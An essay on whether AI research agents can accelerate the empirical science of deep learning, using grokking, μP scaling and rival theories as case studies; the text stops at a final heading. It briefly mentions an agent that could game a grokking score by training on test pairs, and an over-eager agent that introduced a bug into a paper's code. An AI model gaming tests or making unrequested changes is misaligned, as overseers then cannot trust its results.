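# Can AI research agents speed up the empirical science of deep learning?

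## What deep learning science studies and what an AI research agent does

Deep learning science is the experimental and theoretical study of how neural networks train, what they learn and why they generalize. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on a set of training examples. The network generalizes if it also does well on examples outside that set, and researchers hold back a test set to check this. Training dynamics are the changes in the weights, internal representations and errors during training.

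The programmer chooses a network's architecture, data and update rule, so these are all known, but researchers mostly can't explain why the trained network behaves as it does. Practitioners still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

Deep learning science and the engineering of better models have different standards for success. An engineer who changes a setting and gets a lower loss has succeeded, even if no one knows why the change helped. Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to the science to set benchmarks aside and judge a result by what it adds to collective understanding. In practice the two overlap, since they use the same code and hardware, and a good explanation should eventually lead to better models.

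Alignment researchers, who want AI systems to try to do what people want, care about the science of deep learning because two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers differently, and can then behave differently on new inputs. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude that testing alone cannot provide assurance of safety, and that alignment requires understanding how training data shapes a network's internal structure.

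### Five phenomena

Much of the field's work starts from a phenomenon, meaning a repeatable pattern in how networks train or generalize that surprised people at first. Five phenomena come up often.

Grokking can be seen by plotting training and test accuracy against the number of training steps. Training accuracy reaches its maximum early, while test accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, on a small arithmetic task, training accuracy was close to perfect in under a thousand steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million to reach that level.

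Double descent is a pattern in how test error changes with the number of weights. As the network grows, error falls, rises to a peak around the size at which the network can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern as training time increases, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in a linear model, so it is not unique to deep networks.

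In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) produced lottery tickets by training a network, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the remaining weights to their starting values, and training again. They plotted test accuracy against the share of weights kept. On a handwritten-digit task, accuracy matched the full network's until only about 3.6% of the weights remained. When they gave the remaining weights new random starting values instead, accuracy began to drop when around 21% of the weights remained.

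The edge of stability concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most strongly curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives). *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that when every step uses the whole training set, which is rare in practice, sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and hovers there. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature *a*, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η*a*, so if *a* is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Yet in real networks the loss keeps falling, though unevenly.

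Scaling laws relate test loss to the amount of computation, the amount of data or the size of the network. Loss approximately follows a power law, so the points lie close to a straight line on a log-log plot. According to Simon and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably predict the slope of that line from first principles.

The five differ considerably in practical importance. Scaling laws already guide how developers divide their computing budgets. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) classifies grokking, double descent and lottery tickets as edge cases, which challenge intuition but seldom appear in real applications.

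### A grokking experiment, step by step

Grokking is nonetheless a convenient example, because the experiment is small enough to describe in full. This version comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network is a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models. It receives each number as a bare symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7.

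1. Take 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, as the training set and keep the rest as the test set.
2. Draw random starting weights. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, so repeating the run with new seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.
3. Train for 40,000 epochs, or passes over the training set, with weight decay switched on. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which penalizes solutions that need large weights.
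4. Record loss and accuracy on both sets throughout, and plot them.

Training accuracy soon reaches 100%, and by about epoch 1,400 the network has memorized its examples. Test accuracy stays low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbs to nearly 100%. Anyone who had stopped the run at epoch 5,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize its training examples.

Next the experimenter changes one thing at a time. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the network never grokked, and with less weight decay it took longer to grok. The amount of training data also mattered. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network did not generalize within 40,000 epochs; with 30% to 50%, it grokked; with 60% or more, it generalized with no delay. These settings interact. When Nanda and colleagues reduced the modulus from 113 to 53, they had to multiply the weight decay by five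 before the network grokked. With a modulus of 401, none of the weight decays they tried produced grokking, probably because 30% of the pairs is then about 48,000 examples, enough for the network to learn the general solution from the start.

Results can also depend on the random seed. All five seeds in the main experiment grokked, though at different times, so the effect is reliable in that setting. It looks much less reliable in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026), which studied modular arithmetic in a tiny language model with 11,856 weights. Ootani ran most conditions with ten or more seeds and reported the share that grokked. As weight decay increased, that share rose from 20% to 90%, then fell to 0%. Three striking apparent findings from single runs, including that graphics processors suppress grokking, did not hold up when more seeds were run. Changing the number of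 processor threads, which only changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, flipped the outcome in 49 of 300 same-seed comparisons but did not detectably change the overall rate of grokking.

### What a research agent does

A research agent is a language model that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. Around the model sits a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, a memory and a procedure for searching among ideas. The AI Scientist, an early system of this sort, had grokking among its subjects. The details vary from system to system, but the loop is roughly the one a graduate student would follow. Suppose the subject is how weight decay affects grokking:

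| Step | In the grokking setup | Automatic check? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the literature | Find what earlier papers report about weight decay | Partly: a program can confirm that a cited paper exists, but hardly that the agent understood it |
| Propose a hypothesis | "Halving weight decay delays generalization" | No |
| Write code | A script that trains the network at several settings | Partly: the script runs, and no test pair has slipped into the training set |
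| Train | Run every setting with several seeds | Yes: the runs finish and log their losses |
| Read the result | Compare the curves | Partly: the delay is a number, its meaning is not |
| Decide what to do next | Add seeds, try another idea, or drop the question | No |

The automatic checks mostly cover the middle of the loop, and even there they catch less than they appear to. A script can run without an error and still give each weight-decay setting a different seed, so the comparison mixes the effect of weight decay with random variation between seeds. An agent that stopped after one run per setting could easily reach the kind of false conclusion that Ootani had to retract, and no check would flag it unless somebody had already written a rule about seeds into the scaffold.

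The first and last steps require research judgment, often called research taste, which is the ability to pick questions worth answering, see when evidence is too weak, and drop a failing approach. In the tiny-model study, a person still supplied at least part of this judgment. Ootani used AI coding and research agents to help run the experiments, analyse them and draft the paper, and reports having reviewed and verified all the results.

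### Raising a score and explaining a phenomenon

The same grokking setup can supply two very different assignments.

One is to make the network generalize sooner. Power and colleagues measured the number of training steps until test accuracy first reaches 99%. A researcher can fix the task and the share of data, then ask the agent to lower that number. This is a scored task, meaning a research task that a program can grade by a fixed measure. The agent can proceed by hill-climbing, which means making a change, retraining, keeping the change if the score improves, and repeating. It would probably discover weight decay quite soon, since Power and colleagues found that adding it more than halved the data needed for generalization compared with most other changes they tried. The agent can do this without understanding why weight decay works, but it needs some supervision, because an agent that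 can see the test pairs can tune its method to them or train on them. The usual remedy is a held-out test, which the agent never sees while developing its method.

The other assignment is to explain why generalization comes so long after memorization. This question is open-ended because it has no fixed measure of success, and the researcher has to decide what evidence would answer it. Nanda and colleagues' approach began when one of them, Tom Lieberum, noticed that the network's internal activity was oddly periodic. Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm behind the pattern. The network turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. It combines the points for *a* and *b* using the standard trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, which amounts to adding two rotations. Each candidate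 answer *c* then gets the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. The main network does this at five frequencies at once, so the scores of wrong answers tend to cancel.

Knowing the algorithm let the researchers design a new measurement. They deleted the five frequencies from the network's output and tracked the loss on the training examples. This loss rose steadily from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 as the network moved from memorized answers to the circle algorithm, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The sudden jump in test accuracy came at the end of this gradual change, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution.

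Automatic checks also helped. Deleting any one of the five frequencies sharply raised the loss, and deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%, which is good evidence that the network uses this algorithm. But researchers could run those tests only after someone had thought to look at frequencies. The explanation also has limits that no score would have revealed. It took a lot of manual work, it does not predict when a given network will grok, and other researchers have proposed rival accounts of the delay. Ootani's tiny model groks without arranging its digits on a clean circle, so at least that part of the explanation does not apply to every network that groks.

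How much agents can speed up deep learning science is therefore disputed. Some argue that the field is unusually well suited to automation because its experiments are cheap, written in code and easy to check. Others argue that it is hard to automate because progress depends on judging which phenomena matter and what counts as an explanation. A further worry for alignment is that agents might speed up capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able, by just as much. This makes the relative speed-up important, which is how much faster deep learning science goes with AI help divided by how much faster capabilities research goes. If both go three times as fast, the ratio is 1, and understanding of AI systems does not catch up with their capabilities.

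## The case that deep learning science suits automation

Most scientists have to infer the rules of a system from partial observations. Someone who trains a neural network writes the rules down first, and Simon and colleagues base much of their optimism about a theory of deep learning on this. Four ingredients define a training run: the architecture, the data, the objective (the loss) and the update rule. In its simplest form the update rule is

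θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, η is the step size, or learning rate, and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss L rises fastest. The experimenter can also record every weight, gradient, internal signal and loss value along the way.

This argument supports the possibility of a theory, but it doesn't show that agents will build one. Simon and colleagues think AI working in isolation is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and they expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI. Advocates of automation have to add their own premise that an agent loses little by having no body or laboratory if all the evidence reaches it as numbers in files.

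This premise is weakest for the data. A programmer has access to every training example but not to the process that produced them, and nobody has yet found a simple description of natural images or text. Simon and colleagues say the main obstacle is complexity, because a huge number of known quantities interact in ways that nobody can follow by hand. An agent can at least write scripts that test hundreds of candidate measurements, though someone still has to recognize the one that matters.

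### The whole experiment is code

In many sciences, an agent needs people or robots to carry out its plans. Auto-PSYCH, the system in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), develops psychological theories and designs experiments to test them, but the experiments need human participants. The paper contrasts this with machine learning, where agents can already run experiments without humans. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), Yamada, Lange and colleagues also focus their system, The AI Scientist, on machine learning, where experiments typically run entirely on a computer.

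Code also makes experiments unusually repeatable. When Ootani trained the tiny language model from the same seed with 4 and then 16 processor threads, every final weight matched to the last bit. But going from one thread to four changed the outcome for some seeds, so the machine settings must be recorded too. With those fixed, an agent can rerun another agent's experiment exactly, change one line, and know that any difference in that run comes from that line.

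### What a thousand runs cost

Suppose an agent is mapping how weight decay and the amount of training data jointly affect grokking. It tries every combination of 10 weight decays and 5 data fractions, with 20 seeds for each, which makes 1,000 runs.

A representative run of Ootani's 11,856-weight model took 67 seconds on an ordinary processor. A graphics processor (GPU) took 162 seconds, because launching each operation takes longer than the arithmetic at this size. In another comparison, the ordinary processor took 301 seconds. The sweep of 1,000 runs would therefore take from 19 hours to three and a half days on one machine. The runs are independent, so 20 machines could finish it in one to four hours. Ootani gives no price, but if a small cloud machine rents for $0.20 an hour, the sweep would cost between $4 and $17.

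Storing every weight is also practical at this scale. At four bytes per weight, a snapshot of the whole network takes about 47 kilobytes. Saving one after each of 1,500 epochs in all 1,000 runs would take about 71 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

Cheap runs also make it practical to repeat experiments enough times for reliable results. If half of the 20 seeds in some combination grok, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20 percentage points either way, which is too wide for fine comparisons. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 380 seeds per combination, or 19,000 runs, which would cost between $70 and $320 at the same rates. A student could launch the larger sweep by changing one number in a script, so the agent would help with the work around it, such as restarting crashed runs, plotting 50 combinations and investigating unusual results.

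### From narrow networks to wide ones

The case for automation would be weaker if the results of small experiments held only for small networks. The best-developed evidence that some results carry over to larger networks concerns the learning rate. It comes from maximal update parameterization (μP), a set of rules for adjusting a network's starting weights and learning rates to its width (the number of units in each layer).

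Without such rules, the best learning rate changes with width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced μP as a tuning method, shows this in a small image classifier. As the width grew from 256 to 8,192 units, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten, and the narrowest network's best rate worked very badly on the widest.

A stripped-down network from the same paper helps to explain why. It has one input *x*, *n* hidden units and one output:

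f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x.

Under the standard rules, each *u* starts with a typical size of 1 and each *v* with a typical size of 1/√n. The signs are random, so the terms largely cancel and the sum stays around 1 at any width. One training step then adds a multiple θ of each *u* to the matching *v*, which adds θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) to the sum. Squares are never negative, so these terms don't cancel, and they total about θn. If the network is 100 times as wide, the same learning rate moves the output 100 times as far.

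μP divides the learning rate for the *v*'s by *n*, so the addition is about θ at every width. It also starts the *v*'s smaller and raises the learning rate for the *u*'s to match. For the hidden layers of a transformer trained with Adam, a standard optimizer, the rule is to divide the learning rate by *m* when the width grows by a factor of *m*. Someone who finds that 0.01 works best at width 256 would use 0.01/16 = 0.000625 for those layers at width 4,096, with no search at the larger size.

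The savings can be large. *Tensor Programs V* describes tuning a model with 40 million weights and copying the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the main training run. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, by Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025), describes tuning separate settings for each type of component in a 50-million-weight model, a search that would be impractical on a large one, and then using them in a run with about 600 times the compute. At the small size, a model with one shared group of settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the one with separate settings. In the large run, that advantage shrank to 1.32 times.

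μP also has clear limits:

- **Depth.** The basic theory covers width only. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate tuned on a 12-layer image model worked for wider models of similar depth but not for a much deeper one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed additional rules for depth.
- **Length of training.** Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls roughly with the square root of the number of steps. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube-root rule instead.
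- **Regularization.** *Tensor Programs V* lists weight decay among the settings that do not transfer. Later work gives it scaling rules of its own, but it is the setting that matters most in the grokking sweep.
- **Proof.** *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps that real networks depend on. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes this as the first formal proof of transfer across widths.

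There is also some doubt about why the method works. μP assumes that each update lines up with a layer's inputs more closely than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows with width. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this alignment while training language models. The assumption held only briefly at the start. The factor then fell to about one at every width, and weight decay kept changes comparable between narrow and wide networks. A stronger warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, reproduced most of μP's benefit.

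An agent can still use the transfer rule, as developers of large models do. But people had used the rule for years while its standard explanation applied only to the first part of training, and a search for lower loss might not have revealed that limitation. μP is also evidence that settings, rather than phenomena, carry over from small models to large ones. It gives no reason to think that the circle algorithm for modular addition explains how a model with billions of weights generalizes.

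### The mathematical half of the field

Some of deep learning science is closer to theoretical physics than to programming. Researchers solve simplified networks exactly, or calculate what happens as a network's width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to resemble a branch of mechanics, so physics calculations are a reasonable test of whether agents can do this kind of work.

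*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems with checkable answers. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. In one example, an earlier paper had solved a black hole problem in five-dimensional spacetime, and the agent had to rework the equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically. The same task took one of the earlier paper's authors about a day.

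OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's Codex scaffold with web access, solved 49 of the 50 for $116, or about $2.30 each. Without web search it solved 46. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences mean little. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because they extend an existing result with known techniques. Deep learning theory has plenty of similar work, such as deriving μP's rules for a new kind of layer and checking them numerically. The one problem Astra missed was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. This is a concern because theorists do something close to that with training curves, but a single problem is weak evidence, and this one involved some play on the wording of the question.

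AI has also solved problems that are far from routine. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof is 166 pages long, according to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026).

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026), a smaller result from the following month, is about neural networks themselves. It studies what networks can compute with two layers of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The paper gives two proofs of its main theorem and reports that humans supplied the overall strategy for both. In one proof, AI's largest contributions were the proof of one lemma and a key construction for another. In the other, Claude Opus 5.5 worked through small cases with the researchers, spotted patterns in the solutions and proposed the constructions behind two lemmas.

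This looks more like the collaboration that Simon and colleagues expect than full automation, though the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that the human share of the work could shrink. A more lasting reservation is that a theorem about what a network can compute with ideal weights doesn't show which weights training will find. Simon and colleagues argue that the field's main questions have moved from what is possible to what actually happens.

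### How much faster a whole project gets

Even if every premise so far is right, agents speed up only part of a research project. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall effect:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that gets faster, *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, and *S* is the overall speed-up.

Suppose coding, running experiments and plotting take eight weeks of a ten-week project, and choosing the question and judging the results take the other two. If agents do the eight weeks' work 20 times as fast, that work takes 0.4 weeks and the whole project takes 2.4, a speed-up of about 4.2 times. If agents can do only five of the ten weeks' work, at the same rate, the project takes 5.25 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.9 times.

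Faster agents don't help much beyond this point, since even infinitely fast agents would raise the two figures only to 5 and 2. Widening the range of work that agents can do helps more. At *s* = 20, raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the overall speed-up from 4.2 to 6.9. These values of *p* are illustrations rather than measurements, and much of the disagreement about automation is in effect about how large *p* is.

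The formula also leaves out the new work that agents can create, such as having a person check their code and conclusions. One extra week of checking would cut the 4.2-fold speed-up to about 2.9. Gains in quality are missing too, because the formula compares only the time needed for the same project. A researcher who runs 380 seeds instead of 20 may finish no sooner but will have a more trustworthy result.

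### Where experiments stop being cheap

The obvious objection is that the cheap experiments use toy networks, while the behavior people most want to understand appears in the largest models. The table gives rough estimates of how quickly the price of a 1,000-run sweep rises with model size. Its larger sizes come from Mlodozeniec and colleagues. The estimates assume six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and a GPU that performs 200 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

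| Model | One run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 11,856 weights, modular arithmetic | 67 to 301 seconds on an ordinary processor | $4 to $17 |
| 50 million weights, 1.6 billion tokens | about 40 minutes on one GPU | about $1,300 |
| 600 times that compute | about 400 GPU-hours | about $800,000 |

The last row is still far below the frontier. Full recording also becomes impractical. At two bytes per weight, one snapshot of a model with 100 billion weights takes 200 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of the entire grokking sweep archive.

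Work by Simon and colleagues also supports the objection. They note that some phenomena, such as the apparent tendency of different large models to develop similar internal representations, were discovered only through the last few years of scaling. They also expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted settings, which they accept in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. An agent could therefore find something that is true of a tiny network but irrelevant to a large one.

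Defenders of automation can reply that agents can train models at several sizes between the first row of the table and the frontier, measure how a quantity changes with size, and extrapolate, as researchers already do with scaling laws. Many theorists believe that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a grid of points approximates a smooth surface. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. If they are right, moderately large networks should already show the main behavior, with errors that shrink as size grows, which would justify extrapolating from them. But nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

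The reply works best for quantities that change smoothly with size, such as the loss or the best learning rate. It is much weaker for behavior that is absent from small models, because there is no trend to extrapolate. Studying such behavior requires large runs, and few groups can afford to repeat a large run with many seeds. Ootani warns that researchers increasingly infer sharp transitions from expensive single runs, which is how the tiny-model study nearly went wrong.

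Large runs also lower *p*, since an agent can't shorten the weeks a model spends training on a fixed number of GPUs. If waiting takes up half of a project, the speed-up stays below 2 however quickly the agent writes code. Agents can still examine a large model after training, which takes far less compute than training it. But they mostly lack the compute to retrain it many times with one thing changed, the step that made the grokking experiments so informative.

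## The case that deep learning science depends on judgment agents lack

Cheap experiments speed up a science only if they answer questions worth asking. People who doubt that agents can automate deep learning science argue that no program can grade decisions about which phenomena deserve an explanation or what counts as one.

The small networks that make a 1,000-run sweep affordable are also where researchers study grokking, double descent and lottery tickets. Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that explaining such phenomena one by one does the field much good. By June 2025, they report, the papers that introduced the three had 7,272 citations between them, and 149 papers at one 2024 conference mentioned at least one of the three. Their verdicts are roughly these:

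| Phenomenon | Why it seldom matters in practice | What studying it has given the field |
|---|---|---|
| Double descent | Ordinary regularization removes the peak, and scaling studies of language and vision models generally don't show it | A rethink of the textbook view of overfitting |
| Grokking | It mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets; elsewhere researchers have had to inflate the starting weights to produce it | Better measures of hidden progress during training, and attention to rounding errors |
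| Lottery tickets | Finding the small network requires training the full one first | Ideas for pruning, for storing weights at lower precision and for cheaper fine-tuning |

Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, said in 2023 that people should no longer treat it as a research area, though the work still had lessons for how to do science.

Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to use phenomena to refine broad explanatory theories, which apply well beyond those phenomena. They contrast these theories with narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which are fitted to one phenomenon after the fact and have no reliable implications for anything else. Double descent was useful for refining a broad theory because it seemed to contradict the bias–variance tradeoff, the rule that error falls and then rises as a model becomes more complex. Anyone who trusted that rule would stop enlarging a model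 once its error began to rise.

They invented an example of the narrow kind. They took published cases of double descent and grokking, rounded the networks' weights and counted the primes among them. The count tracked test performance in both cases, though computing it required no test labels. But controlling how many weights are prime would not improve a network.

Jeffares and van der Schaar write about human researchers, so extending their argument to agents is an inference, but it seems a natural one because an agent that can script hundreds of measurements can also find many coincidences. If each irrelevant measurement has a 1% chance of tracking a test curve by luck, an agent that tries 300 independent ones has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Repeating the training with new seeds would expose most of these flukes, but it might not expose the prime count, which could depend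 in a repeatable way on how large the weights are.

The verdicts also depend on what the research is for. Jeffares and van der Schaar judge it by its eventual usefulness, broadly defined. An alignment researcher could value grokking more than they do, because it is a clean example of a network replacing one algorithm with another while its training accuracy stays near 100%, and more experiments on grokking wouldn't settle that disagreement.

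### Three explanations of one delay

Grokking also shows how hard it is to tell when someone has explained a phenomenon. Serious evidence supports at least three accounts of the delay between memorizing and generalizing.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe a competition between two circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into answers. One memorizes the training examples and the other computes the general rule. Training with weight decay roughly minimizes

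L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where L is the loss on the training examples, λ is the strength of weight decay and ‖θ‖ is the norm, or overall size, of the weights. Confident correct answers lower the first term but need larger weights, which raise the second. An efficient circuit gets confident answers out of small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and then gradually shifts its weight to the general circuit. Varma and colleagues built a toy simulation with these ingredients, and it grokked. When they made both circuits learn at the same speed, the delay disappeared.

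Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, put the delay down to late feature learning. Early in training, the network is "lazy", and its output stays close to

f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ stands for the starting weights. The features, ∇f(w₀, x), are fixed, so the network can only recombine the ones it happened to start with. That can be enough to fit the training examples without finding the rule. Later the features themselves change and test loss falls. Kumar and colleagues control this with a number α that multiplies the network's output. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly move. Lowering α made grokking vanish, even in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

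Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, examine the computer's arithmetic. A network assigns each candidate answer a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If *m* is the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the others combined, the loss on that example is log(1 + e^(−m)). Once every training answer is correct, training can keep lowering this loss by scaling up the weights, which increases *m* without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient soon points largely in this direction, and they attribute the delay to this effect.

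If nothing stops the growth, the numbers eventually exceed the precision of the computer's arithmetic. At *m* = 17, e^(−m) is about 0.00000004, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1.00000004 to exactly 1. The loss becomes zero, the gradient for the correct answer vanishes, and learning can stop before the network generalizes. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay. They also built an optimizer that discards the part of each gradient pointing along the current weights. This removed the delay before generalization, and one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

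Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, repaired the rounding error by rewriting the formula so that the computer never adds the tiny number directly to 1. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the repaired version grokked faster on all five seeds, but it still grokked, so rounding was not the basic cause of the delay there. On another task, without weight decay, test accuracy under the standard formula fell from 61% to 23% when the margin reached the rounding limit, while the repaired version reached 85%. Barron and colleagues add that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training, which fits the verdict in the table.

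### Why explanation has no ready score

An agent can't hill-climb on explanations without a way to score them. A good explanation of the delay should show how to remove it, but scoring explanations that way wouldn't identify the best one, because three different methods would get full marks. Kumar and colleagues can remove the delay by lowering α, Prieto and colleagues can remove it by changing the optimizer, and adding enough training data also works.

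Fit to existing results isn't a much better way to choose between the explanations. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while the norm of its weights increased. This is a difficulty for Varma and colleagues' explanation, in which weight decay favors the circuit that needs smaller weights. They accept that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete, but suspect that gradient descent has a similar built-in bias. Kumar and colleagues don't derive how much data or training time the transition needs in their lazy account, and Prieto and colleagues object that this account leaves unclear why deeper networks often need weight decay to start learning features.

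The accounts may be compatible. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), weight decay can trigger or speed up the shift from lazy to feature learning, which would make two of the accounts parts of one process. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says that weight norm and grokking are often correlated, but that the causes remain unclear. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the counterexamples to argue for looking at learned representations instead of weights, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which the delay can persist without weight decay.

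Completeness would be an even worse score. A full record of every weight, activation and gradient accounts for everything the network does, and Jeffares and van der Schaar call this a perfect explanation in a trivial sense. The same record also makes the field convenient for agents. Simon and colleagues want a theory to make quantitative predictions that experiments can falsify, which a program could check. But they also want it to be intuitive and to sacrifice detail for insight, because a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world, and it is hard to see how a program would grade intuitiveness or insight.

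### Predicting behavior nobody had reported

One strong argument for Varma and colleagues' account is that they used it to predict behavior that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. The general circuit's efficiency should not change as the training set grows, because a general rule already covers any new example. The memorizing circuit should become less efficient because it has to store each new example. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient on very small training sets and the general rule on large ones, with a critical size in between where they are equally efficient.

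They tested the premise directly. As the training set grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but networks that relied on the general circuit did not.

Suppose someone takes a network that has already grokked and continues training it on a subset of the data smaller than the critical size. Memorizing is now more efficient than generalizing, so test accuracy should collapse, even without new examples. The collapse should set in sharply as the subset shrinks past the critical size. The final accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because the critical size depends only on the relative efficiency of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues ran this experiment, observed all three results, and called the effect ungrokking.

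They also thought that near the critical size the two circuits might end up sharing the network, giving middling test accuracy, which they called semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs, with ten seeds at each of 20 sizes, and at least six clearly semi-grokked. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking. The theory also allowed for one circuit to dominate, so finding no semi-grokking would not have refuted it. But if networks had kept their test accuracy however small the subset, the absence of ungrokking would have cast serious doubt on the theory.

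No comparable experiment follows from counting prime weights. But even with a good theory, someone had to think of taking a network that already worked and training it on less data. An agent told to reduce the grokking delay would have no reason to try that.

### Conceptual steps inside ordinary experiments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they mainly ask whether a metric improved. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask fuzzier questions about whether an experiment was interesting and how to interpret it, but new data and mathematics constrain their answers. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think and argue.

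Carlsmith considers normal science harder to evaluate than work scored by a metric, but is fairly optimistic about automating it because humans have a good record of judging it. He counts experimental alignment research as normal science, and as an unusually favorable case because researchers can inspect the models and run tests at computer speed. Most deep learning science seems to fit this category too.

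Doubters answer that normal science is full of conceptual steps. Before researchers can use an experiment to correct their beliefs, someone has to ask whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, because repeating the experiment would only reproduce any flaw in the measurement.

In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described slingshots, sudden spikes in training loss that coincide with jumps in test accuracy, and suggested that they might cause grokking. The spikes are repeatable, but *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces them to rounding in the loss calculation, and they disappear in 64-bit arithmetic. Barron and colleagues' repair also removes them. While rounding sets the correct answer's gradient to zero, the optimizer's running average of gradient sizes shrinks toward zero. When the gradient returns, the optimizer divides by that tiny average and takes a huge step. An agent could have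 measured slingshots over thousands of seeds and fitted a neat formula to them without suspecting that rounding caused them.

Carlsmith's categories allow for this, because they depend on how people check an idea, however hard it was to think of. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, since experiments and mathematics could test it. The suspicion about rounding was just as testable. Once somebody had it, switching to 64-bit numbers was an easy way to check it.

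An agent's report of a flaw in a measurement is easier to check than its conclusion that the measurement looks fine, because nobody can easily confirm that the agent hasn't missed something. Rewarding it for the flaws it finds won't show how many it overlooks.

Barron and colleagues had a small problem of this sort in an earlier version of their paper, which contained code that failed on some extreme inputs. They believe an over-eager AI agent introduced the bug while simplifying the code, probably to match the paper's equations. The simplified formula was mathematically equivalent to the original but behaved differently on a computer, and such differences were the subject of the paper. They credit Muhammad Maaz, who wrote a paper on property-based testing, which checks code on many automatically generated inputs, with finding the bug. So automatic checks can catch such mistakes, provided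 someone has decided what to check.

### Whether agents could learn judgment

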